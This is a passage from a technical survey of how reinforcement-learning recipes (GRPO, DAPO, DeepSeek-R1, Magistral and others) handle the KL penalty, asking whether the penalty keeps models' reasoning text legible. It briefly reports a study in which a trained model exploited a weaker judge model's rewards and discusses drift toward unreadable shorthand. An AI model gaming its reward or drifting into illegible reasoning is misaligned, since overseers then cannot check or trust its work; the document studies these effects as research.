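GRPO also shifts the balance between reward and penalty by dividing the reward signal by the group's standard deviation. With one right answer in 16, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the division makes the reward signal about four times larger and leaves the penalty unchanged. This is equivalent to cutting β to a quarter. With eight right answers in 16, it is equivalent to halving β. The penalty therefore constrains the model least where successes are rare, which is also where the optimum guarantees the least about legibility.

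## Training reports: who kept the penalty, who dropped it, and why

Developers who publish their training recipes have mostly set β at 0.001 or lower, and many have removed the KL penalty altogether.

### DAPO's case for removing it

The DAPO team tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek had used the R1-Zero method to train Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, to a score of 47 on AIME 2024. The team's first GRPO run on the same model reached 30. Its final recipe, which it released in March 2025 with code and data, reached 50.

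*DAPO* argues against the penalty in one short paragraph. The penalty suits training on human preferences, where the aim is to change the model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. But when a model learns long reasoning, its distribution can diverge a long way from the initial model, so the restriction "is not necessary".

This does not follow as stated. Unrestrained training moves a model a long way, but the model may not have needed to move that far, and the closed-form optimum puts the distance that accuracy requires at only a few nats. A better version of the argument starts from the team's observation that the model almost never went back over its earlier steps early in the run, but did so readily later. Suppose a trained model rechecks its work twenty times in a solution, each time with a phrase that the pretrained model gives a probability of 0.001. Each recheck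 adds at most 6.9 nats to the divergence, so the twenty together add at most 138. At DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, that is a penalty of up to about 5.5, while the reward for a right answer is 1. A penalty strong enough to preserve a base model's prose would therefore also keep it reasoning in its old, short way.

This is a serious objection to a strong penalty toward a base model, but it is much less serious if the penalty is weak or the reference model already rechecks its work.

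In the notation used above for GRPO, the DAPO objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{DAPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|o_1|+\dots+|o_G|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}C_{i,t}\Big]$$

The β term is gone, and three other things have changed:

- The sum runs over all tokens in the group with equal weight, where GRPO first averages within each answer.
- The clipping range is lopsided, so a token's probability can fall by 20% in a round but rise by 28%.
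- The average covers only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer. The team calls this dynamic sampling.

Dynamic sampling also affects the penalty, because it discards the groups in which the penalty alone drives the update. A developer who adds β back to a DAPO recipe but keeps dynamic sampling loses the pull toward the reference model that those groups would have provided.

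### An ablation with no row for the penalty

The team added its techniques one at a time and reported the AIME 2024 score after each.

| Change, added in order | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 |
| Leave answers cut off at the length limit out of the update | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise answers near the length limit | 41 |
| Weight every token equally | 42 |
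| Skip groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The table has no row for the KL penalty. The team calls its baseline "naive GRPO" and gives the GRPO formula with the penalty included, but the paper does not state whether the baseline run used it. If it did, the team removed the penalty somewhere between the first row and the last without measuring the effect separately. If it did not, every score from 30 to 50 comes from a run without the penalty. In either case, the 20-point gain is not evidence about the effect of the KL penalty.

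The closest thing to a test is the comparison with DeepSeek's 47 points. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that run used the same β and replacement schedule as R1-Zero, so a recipe without a penalty beat one with a weak penalty by three points, or about one question on the 30-question AIME 2024. The two runs also used different training questions and length limits (20,480 tokens for DAPO, 32,768 for DeepSeek), and only one of them used DAPO's other techniques. Training reports are good evidence of what developers did and the reasons they gave, but poor evidence of what any one term contributed, because recipes differ in many ways at once.

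### Gibberish in overlong answers

The DAPO team did not measure legibility. The paper excerpts two solutions, chosen to show the model rechecking its work, and both excerpts are in ordinary English and mathematics. But the team observed that excessively long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, and two of its techniques address such answers.

The first is the equal weighting of tokens. Suppose fifteen attempts at a question run to 2,000 tokens each and a sixteenth rambles for 20,000. GRPO gives each attempt a sixteenth of the weight, so each token of the rambling one counts for a tenth as much as a token elsewhere. With equal weighting, the rambling attempt gets 40% of the weight, so the update pushes much harder against the gibberish if the answer is wrong and much harder in favour of it if the answer is right. The outcome reward still decides the direction of the update,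 so equal weighting helps legibility only to the extent that gibberish tends to come with wrong answers.

The second is the length penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480. A right answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. The penalty discourages endless repetition, but it also encourages the model to pack more into fewer tokens, which may not help a human reader.

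A third technique may have the opposite effect. In early runs, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, had collapsed, and the answers to some questions were nearly identical. To keep entropy up, the team raised the upper clipping limit. With the higher limit, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.85 in 18 rounds instead of the usual 25. A KL penalty penalizes such unlikely tokens most. The team links excessive entropy to gibberish and reports that a slow rise worked best. DAPO therefore removed the main penalty on improbable text and made it easier for such text to spread. The team did not score the reasoning, so whether it suffered is unknown.

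### DeepSeek's moving reference

Like the DAPO team, DeepSeek had observed that a model can end up far from its starting point over thousands of steps. But DeepSeek kept the penalty and moved the reference, to balance the model's room to explore against the stability of training.

A moving reference weakens the penalty on habits that develop gradually. DeepSeek counted ten words that signal second thoughts, such as "however", "mistake" and "wait", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Suppose the base model gives "wait" a probability of 0.001 at some point in the text and training raises this tenfold every 400 steps. With a frozen reference, the penalty for each use would reach 6.9 nats. With the moving reference, it would never exceed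 about 2.3 nats, and it would fall to zero once the reference had the habit too. The penalty would shrink in the same way for a habit that makes the text harder to read.

Lambert explains the usual intuition that the starting model, most often an instruction-tuned one, has a style worth staying close to. R1-Zero's training started from a base model, and every later reference was one of its own checkpoints, so no one had chosen the reference for its prose. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese may come from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. If so, the reference would have assigned a fairly high probability to a Chinese word in an English derivation, and the penalty for writing one would have been small even at a larger β.

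The finished model, R1, also tests a weak penalty toward a moving reference, because DeepSeek began its training from readable text. Annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, a language model used their versions as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek also warns that this vivid style reflects its own engineering and may lead to unwarranted trust.

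DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning with the same β and replacement schedule, and added its language reward. The clipping range ε was 10, so a token's probability could in principle rise elevenfold in one round, and clipping restrained the model very little.

After all this the output was still sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". DeepSeek sampled new reasoning from the model, kept only correct answers, threw out texts with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and fine-tuned on the roughly 600,000 that were left, together with other data. A readable start, a weak KL penalty and a language reward had not been enough between them, so R1's prose owes a good deal to this filtering. (Outside researchers have since examined how readable R1's text really is.)

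### What readability cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek attributes a drop in performance to the language reward, based on a small experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same rewritten examples as R1. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it consistency fell steadily during training. Mathematics scores were comparable with and without the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower with it. This is weak evidence that legible reasoning must be worse reasoning. The reward is also crude, since a string of unconnected English words would earn full marks.

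The wider effect on performance is harder to measure, because the stages of R1's training differ in much besides legibility. On AIME 2024, R1-Zero scored 77.9%. An early version of R1, trained on the small set of rewritten examples, scored 59.0%. The score rose to 74.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning and to 79.8% in the final model. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. R1 was also about four points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but far better at competitive programming. None of these differences isolates the effect of making the text readable, but they show that it did not greatly reduce performance on every kind of task.

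### When the starting model already reasons

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) respond to DAPO's argument, observing that the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models that have had no fine-tuning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning and could already write coherent long solutions. A penalty does not hinder such a model from learning to reason at length, because the reference already does so.

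Their β was 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's. By the earlier arithmetic, this caps the average divergence at 10,000 nats per text, or more than one nat per token for an answer of 8,000 tokens, so the penalty can hardly have constrained the wording. They still found that the KL term could dominate the loss late in training and shrink the updates. They therefore reset the reference to a recent snapshot, and restarted the optimizer, whenever validation scores fell or improvement stalled. When they extended the first run unchanged, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. Training recovered after a reset.

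Their evidence for the penalty concerns entropy. They compared plain GRPO without a penalty against three alternatives: a β of 0.0001, DAPO's higher clipping limit, and a bonus that switches on when entropy gets too low. Entropy fell steeply in the plain run, and each alternative slowed the fall to some degree. They adopted the penalty and the higher clipping limit together, and write that the combination helps maintain "coherent, high-quality generations". They did not measure coherence, and one episode counts against the claim. During the third of their eight training runs, with the penalty on, answers suddenly grew much longer, mainly because the model repeated its answer and failed to stop. They responded by reducing the reward for answers that did not end properly.

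Periodic resets have some theoretical support. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a strong penalty toward the base model limits how much the model can improve, while a weak one does not stop it from losing good responses that the base model could write. Periodic resets avoid this tradeoff in principle, provided that training solves each stage accurately enough. R1-Zero's training probably did not meet that condition.

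### Compute cost and imitation

Mistral, the French AI company, reports in *Magistral* (2025), the paper on its reasoning models, that it dropped the penalty because the model diverges substantially from the reference under GRPO even with the penalty, and because keeping a copy of the reference to compute the divergence takes more compute than Mistral finds justified.

Mistral's first reason for dropping the penalty is a more careful version of DAPO's. It says that the penalty, as people usually set it, fails to hold the model back, which is what R1-Zero would lead one to expect. It leaves open what a stronger setting would do. The second reason is practical. Every text the model writes also has to go through the reference, which is as large as the model in training. DeepSeek kept the reference anyway and moved models in and out of the processors' memory to make room. The extra computation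 is probably small next to generation, because the reference can process a finished text in one pass, while writing the text takes a pass for every token. If a penalty did keep reasoning legible, that benefit would justify the extra work. Mistral weighed the work against a different benefit, alignment with the initial model.

Mistral also drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, saying that they contribute nothing to the loss, which is true only without the penalty.

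Other developers dropped the KL penalty when they adopted DAPO's recipe. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, lists the removal with dynamic sampling and equal token weighting as choices made "following DAPO". Its largest experiment started from a version of Qwen3 that already scored 70.9% on AIME 2025, and training with outputs of up to 128,000 tokens raised this to 85.1%. DAPO's argument for dropping the penalty was about a base model, whereas this model already reasoned at length, the case in which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found the penalty still useful. When Du and colleagues tried DAPO's higher clipping limit in one of their set-ups, entropy exploded, and they chose a different method.

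### Different strengths for different domains

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) keeps the KL term in its GRPO objective, now with a corrected estimator. It reports that domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in some, including mathematics, a relatively weak penalty or none at all can give better performance.

DeepSeek's finding is stronger evidence than DAPO's remark because DeepSeek trained in many domains and could use the penalty in any of them. The finding is still about performance, and its most plausible explanation has little to do with prose. A program checks the mathematical answers, while a model grades general tasks against a rubric written for each prompt. The pattern DeepSeek found is what we would expect if the penalty protects against a faulty reward, which is the old justification for using it.

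V3.2 uses other methods to control the language of its reasoning text. DeepSeek rewards language consistency directly on reasoning and agent tasks, and it also uses top-p sampling, which restricts the model to the most probable next tokens, up to a set total probability. A stray foreign word that is very improbable at that point therefore never appears, and training never reinforces it. The two copies of the model in the GRPO formula must then choose from the same shortened list, and DeepSeek found that this combination kept the language consistent. Top-p sampling prevents the model from writing an improbable token, whereas a KL penalty penalizes the token after the model has written it. But the shortened list depends on the current model, not the reference, so top-p sampling no longer excludes a strange word once it has become fairly probable.

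### Agents and the recipes of 2026

Most of the 2026 recipes that Lambert surveys in his lecture train agents, which are models that work through a task over many turns by calling tools. In these recipes, the penalty toward a reference model is disappearing. Z.ai's GLM-5 drops it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own group first tried a small penalty in TMax, its recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the group settled on a β of zero.

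| Recipe | Reference model | β | Stated reason | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero and R1 | Latest model, every 400 steps | 0.001 | Balances exploration and stability | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DAPO | None | 0 | Long reasoning can diverge far anyway | *DAPO* |
| Magistral | None | 0 | Model diverges regardless; compute cost | *Magistral* |
| NVIDIA's 1.5B model | Recent snapshot, reset when training falters | 0.0001 | Stability and entropy | *Scaling Up RL* |
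| UloRL | None | 0 | Follows DAPO | Du and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kept, at least in some domains | Varies; weak or zero can suit mathematics | Domains benefit from different strengths | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| GLM-5 | None | 0 | Faster improvement | Lambert |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None | 0 | None quoted | Lambert |
| TMax | None | 0 | A small penalty lowered reward | Lambert |

No developer cites legible reasoning as a reason for keeping or dropping the penalty. The NVIDIA team's remark about coherent text comes closest. Judging by their reports, the developers who dropped the penalty were thinking about reward, stability and compute, and did not weigh a possible loss of readability.

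Lambert attributes the shift to a change in what makes training unstable. An agent's attempt can run past twenty turns, and the software that generates the text may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on it, or use a slightly older copy of the model. These mismatches build up. In TMax, instability grew beyond ten turns and was absent below five. The newer recipes therefore compare the model being trained with the copy that generated the text, and exclude any token on which the two disagree too much from the update.

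Like clipping, such a mask does not limit cumulative drift from the original model. Lambert shows a public run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with β at zero, in which the reward rises while the divergence from the original model increases and then fluctuates. He calls this a healthy curve. That is true of the reward, but neither reward nor divergence shows whether the reasoning text is still readable.

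## How the penalty is computed, and its measured effect on accuracy

Training reports compare whole recipes, so they cannot isolate the penalty's effect on accuracy. Controlled experiments can, but their results depend on how the code computes the penalty, because two programs with the same penalty coefficient β can update a model in different directions.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

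The exact KL divergence between two models over whole texts is a sum over every text they could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to sum. At a single position, given the text before it, the sum has only 50,000 terms, which is manageable, but there are too many possible preceding texts to compute it for all of them. Training code therefore estimates the divergence from texts that the model samples.

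Two estimators dominate, K1 and K3. For a sampled token $o_t$, with all probabilities conditional on the question and the text so far,

$$\mathrm{K1}_t=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t)},\qquad \mathrm{K3}_t=r_t-1-\ln r_t,\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)}$$

K3 is K1 plus $r_t-1$. Over tokens drawn from the trained model, $r_t$ averages 1, so the added term averages zero and both estimators give the reverse KL on average. In the earlier two-token example, where training moves the model's probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, K1 is 0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second, while K3 is 0.14 for the first and 2.39 for the second. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, both estimators average 0.37 nats.

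*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the simple sampled estimate, K1, is known to be noisy and can be negative, although a true KL cannot. K3 is never negative and varies much less when the two models are close. If the reference model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, K1 is 0.095 for the first token and −0.105 for the second, while K3 is 0.004 and 0.006. GRPO uses K3.

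### In the reward or in the loss

A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, or it can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training differentiates. The placement matters because a change in the weights affects the average divergence in two ways. It changes the estimate for each text, and it changes how often the model writes each text:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t K_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla K_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t K_t\Big)\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(o)\Big]$$

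Putting the estimate in the loss produces only the first term on the right, and putting it in the reward produces only the second. The correct gradient is generally the sum of the two. For K1, however, the first term is the average of $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples, which equals the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so the term is zero, and putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient.

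*A Comedy of Estimators* analyzes the four combinations for on-policy training, where the model learns only from texts its current version wrote, and then tests each on real models.

| Estimator and placement | What the penalty minimizes on average | Training behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL over the whole text | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing; it only adds noise | Often unstable |
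| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus the forward KL at each token | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

The two-token example explains the third row. When the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, reverse KL minus forward KL is 0.37 − 0.51, or −0.14. At 0.999 and 0.001 it is about −2.1, and it falls without limit as the second token's probability approaches zero. The term is meant to keep the model near the reference, but it rewards the model for dropping a token that the reference produces half the time.

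*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that differentiating a KL estimate as a loss usually gives the wrong gradient, and lists open-source releases that do this. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, such errors have spread to widely used training libraries, although VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL all have a setting that puts K1 in the reward.

### The capped push of GRPO's usual choice

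GRPO puts K3 in the loss. Differentiating K3 for a sampled token gives $(1-r_t)\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(o_t)$, so each update pushes down the log-probability of that token with weight $\beta(1-r_t)$. Averaging over every token $a$ that the model might write at that position gives

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}\Big)\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a)=-\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

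The right-hand side is the gradient of forward KL at that position. It differs from the gradient of forward KL over whole texts because the trained model, rather than the reference, generated the preceding text. So the GRPO formula uses reverse KL, but the usual code minimizes something closer to forward KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports measurements that agree with this derivation. Over training, the forward KL from the base model stayed lower with K3 in the loss than with K1 in the reward.

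Since $r_t$ cannot be negative, the push against a token never exceeds β, however strange the token is. With K1 in the reward, the push from the same token is β times the log-ratio, which has no ceiling. For a token that the trained model writes half the time:

| Probability under the reference | Push with K3 in the loss | Push with K1 in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 β | 0.7 β |
| 0.05 | 0.9 β | 2.3 β |
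| 0.001 | 0.998 β | 6.2 β |
| 0.000001 | about β | 13.1 β |

GRPO's usual penalty is nearly the same for a word that has a one-in-twenty probability under the reference model as for one that has a one-in-a-million probability. The per-token penalties calculated earlier for the theoretical objective, such as 11.5 nats for a stray foreign word, therefore overstate how strongly the usual code penalizes such words.

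A rough calculation shows how much the two forms of the penalty differ. Suppose that at some point in a text the model writes a word with a reference probability of one in a million half the time, and otherwise an ordinary word that the reference nearly always writes. Half of the attempts are correct, so correct attempts have an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and β is 0.04. Ignoring clipping and the rest of the text, K3 in the loss lets the odd word become more frequent if attempts that contain it are correct more than 52% of the time and the others less than 48%. With K1 in the reward, those thresholds are 64% and 36%. At R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the required gap in accuracy is only 0.7 percentage points with K1 in the reward and 0.1 with K3 in the loss.

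Forward KL has one advantage for readable text, since it pushes the model back toward habits it has dropped. If the reference explains a step half the time and the model does so once in a thousand attempts, $r_t$ is 500 and the update raises the probability of the explanation with a weight of 499 β. But that update happens only when the model writes the explanation, so the correction is large but rare, and it never happens if the explanation no longer appears in the samples.

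Putting half the squared log-ratio, known as K2, in the loss removes the cap. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives the correct gradient for the reverse KL at each token. In the last row of the table, the push from K2 would be 13.1 β.

### Divergence that a token leads to later

A penalty in the loss also ignores the divergence a token leads to later. Suppose the reference and the trained model are equally likely to open a bracket, but the trained model then fills it with twenty tokens of private shorthand, each 5 nats from the reference. Each shorthand token gets a push of at most β. The bracket gets none, because its own $r_t$ is 1, although it led to 100 nats of divergence.

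Yao and colleagues derive what the gradient of a KL-penalized objective should contain. The weight on token $i$ is

$$A_i-\beta\sum_{j\ge i}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(o_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_j)}$$

where $A_i$ is the usual advantage and the sum runs over this token and everything after it. The bracket now gets a push of 100 β. So does every innocent word before it in the same attempt, but those words also appear in attempts without shorthand, and over many samples the blame settles on the bracket.

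On average, this gives the same gradient as including K1 in the reward, which penalizes each token for the whole text's divergence, because the part that comes before the token cancels out. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* changes the order of operations by standardizing the rewards within each group before subtracting the KL sum.

Adding the KL penalty before or after normalization matters because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is right and the KL is already in the reward, the rewards differ only in KL. The division scales those differences to a standard deviation of 1, so a β of 0.001 has the same effect as a β of 1. Yao and colleagues report that putting KL in the reward made GRPO collapse at all three model sizes they tried. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that K1 in the reward worked best, but its synchronous runs subtracted the average reward of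 the other attempts and did not divide. The division probably explains much of the disagreement, although the two teams also used different models and data.

Another flaw is that GRPO reuses texts from the snapshot $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ after the model has changed, but corrects for this only in the reward term, with the ratio $w_{i,t}$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the KL term needs the same correction and multiplies K3 by that ratio.

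### Does the KL term give credit for good steps?

Yao and colleagues describe their correction as process-level credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but the KL sum differs from token to token. Whether the correction amounts to process supervision depends on what those differences track. If it did, a KL penalty would do much more than the theory suggested.

At the exact optimum there is something to the claim. Yao and colleagues show that the implied reward for a partial text rises, at each token, by β times the log-ratio between the optimal model and the reference. The closed-form solution gives that log-ratio a meaning:

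$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(o_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t)}=\ln\frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}$$

$V$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference's possible continuations from that point. When β is small, the right-hand side is close to the log of the factor by which the token multiplies the reference's chance of reaching a right answer. A token that raises the chance from 10% to 50% scores ln 5, or about 1.6.

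That signal is useful, but it doesn't measure validity. A false line that leaves the chance unchanged scores zero, and a lucky guess that raises the chance from 1% to 100% scores 4.6, more than most sound steps.

During training, before the model reaches the optimum, the KL sum carries even less information. At the first update the trained model is identical to the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and each token gets the plain outcome reward. Later log-ratios measure only how far training has already moved the model. As the earlier token penalties showed, once the model assigns both a probability near 1, the KL term penalizes a sound but surprising step more than a plausible wrong digit. Any information in the term about which of the two led to right answers came from the outcome reward, and the term itself only resists the change.

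The credit each token receives depends on how close the trained model is to the reference model at that token and at later ones. The credit is process-level in the sense that it varies from token to token, but it is not process supervision.

### Accuracy with the penalty computed correctly

The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* keep the reference frozen at the initial model, which few training recipes do. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 and texts of up to 1,024 tokens. After 250 steps, the team tested the models on two mathematics problem sets and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered.

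K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss on every test. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on the science questions. For Llama, it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. These gains are relative to K3 in the loss, not to training without a penalty. Accuracy fell as β rose for both models on nearly every test, so these runs give no reason to think that the penalty itself raised accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe the extreme case, β = 1.0, as a uniform penalty that discourages useful departures from the reference as much as harmful ones.

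The faulty combinations behaved as the derivation predicts. Putting K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. With K1 in the loss, stable runs matched training without a penalty, but Qwen became unstable at β = 0.3 and 1, and Llama at every β except 0.1. With four updates on each batch of samples, Qwen collapsed at every β.

The penalty helped most clearly in asynchronous training, where some machines generate texts while others update the model, so the texts come from a version several updates old. The team let the lag reach ten updates and set β to 0.005, training one model on MATH and another, Qwen3-4B, on a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward again gave the better final model. The result is relevant to large developers, who often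 train asynchronously, although Lambert's survey suggests that many now handle stale samples by masking tokens instead.

### Accuracy with the penalty removed

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *CARE-RFT*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH using GRPO, DAPO and a later variant, GSPO, each with and without a penalty toward a fixed reference (β = 0.04). Removing the penalty raised MATH scores by 9 to 12.5 percentage points in all six pairs, but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, by 13 to 17 points. It also worsened calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

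Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 12,000 mathematics problems, with mixed results. They report pass@16, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model | Test | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO (Li, Cao and colleagues) | MATH | 61.0 | 51.0 |
| | TruthfulQA | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO (Li, Cao and colleagues) | MATH | 72.4 | 60.2 |
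| | TruthfulQA | 41.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Yao and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (Yao and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Yao and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 |

In the last three rows, the penalty is GRPO's usual one in the loss. It raised the 4B model's score by 17 points, barely changed the 1.7B model's, and slightly lowered the largest model's. The future-KL version scored 27.0, 41.1 and 63.9 on the same test. It was by far the best for the largest model but worse than the ordinary penalty for the 4B model. Some of these differences are probably noise, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and the error bars seem to come from resampling answers rather than repeating the training. Pass@16 also favors varied attempts, and a KL penalty helps preserve that variety.

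In an ICLR 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues claim gains of up to six points over DAPO. They trained Qwen3-4B with corrected KL terms, and their final scores on AIME 2025 ranged from 47.0% to 52.6%, against 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO. One entry in their table has a final score above its own best score, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The comparison is also weak evidence about a frozen reference, because they periodically reset the reference to the current model. Resetting removes Mistral's objection about compute, since the program can store the old model's probabilities when it generates the texts, but the model can still drift as far from its original prose as R1-Zero did. They also did not report results for their method with β at zero, so the gain could come from their different clipping.

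### Relaxing the penalty where it gets in the way

If a uniform penalty reduces accuracy, it may be possible to relax it only in some places. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) tried this on a small scale in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Almost all of its mistakes came from a few critical tokens, at the steps that process the extra digit. The model never recovered from getting one of these tokens wrong, and the pretrained model was noticeably less certain on them than on others.

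One variant multiplies the penalty at each token by a measure of the pretrained model's certainty, so the penalty is weak where that model is uncertain. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens repeatedly rose and then fell back to its starting value. With the weighted penalty, it rose and stayed high, and accuracy was much better.

The result shows that a penalty can undo learning where it matters most. Extending it to reasoning models is less straightforward, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. Their certainty measure compares the model's entropy with the highest possible entropy, and their model worked with single characters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model split evenly between two tokens still counts as 94% certain. When the model is uncertain, the weighting also relaxes the penalty on every token, including odd ones. It doesn't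 help when the pretrained model is confident and wrong.

Li, Cao and colleagues instead relax the penalty depending on the token. They measure divergence from a blend of the reference and the current model, which caps the penalty on anything the model has come to write more often. On the 3B model this recovered nearly all the lost MATH accuracy (60.0) and kept most of the factual accuracy (46.5 on TruthfulQA). The drawback for readable reasoning looks large, because at their setting the penalty pushes against a one-in-a-million word only about 0.02 β harder than against a perfectly ordinary one. This cap is far tighter than that of K3 in the loss. The remaining penalty mostly resists dropping things the reference would write, and the factual scores suggest that this was the part that helped factual accuracy.

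A third approach is better suited to preserving legibility. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the total probability of a correct response from the relative probabilities among correct responses. An ordinary penalty toward an imperfect reference leaves some wrong answers even at the optimum, and the paper shows that this remaining error disappears once the two are separated. In theory, a penalty on the relative probabilities alone would discourage training from replacing readable solutions with unreadable ones, without limiting accuracy.

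### When dropping it pays

Removing the penalty helps most when a base model has to learn a new way of working, a program checks the answers, the samples are fresh and the penalty would otherwise pull the model strongly toward a frozen reference. The MATH results of Li, Cao and colleagues fit these conditions, and DAPO's stated reason for dropping the penalty is reasonable under them. Removing it hurts when samples are stale, and it also hurts abilities that the training doesn't exercise, such as factual recall. For mid-sized models, the ordinary penalty can help even on mathematics, for reasons that nobody has established.

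The older argument for the penalty is also doubtful when the reward is unreliable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards from a weaker judge model, then scored it with a stronger one. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 made no useful difference, and the model exploited the weaker judge to a similar degree throughout. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own certainty, a β of 0.005 slowed the decline in response length but did not substantially improve final accuracy.

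These experiments measured accuracy, entropy, response length and divergence, but not whether anyone could follow the reasoning text. Li, Cao and colleagues come closest to addressing legibility when they argue that lowering the probability of every token in a wrong attempt erodes grammar and coherence along with the mistake. They found that training only on wrong attempts cut MATH accuracy from 41% to 29% without the penalty, but left it at 40% with the penalty. Because these scores cover only the answers, the claim about grammar remains a conjecture.

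## Experiments on whether reasoning text stays legible

A few small experiments score the reasoning text that models produce after outcome training. Most ran without a KL penalty, so they are better evidence of how the text drifts without one than of what the penalty does.

### Outcome training against imitation

Sullivan and Koller tested their account of language drift on three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using DAPO with a reward for the right final answer and, separately, supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's worked solutions. After searching for good settings, they ran each method on each model with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

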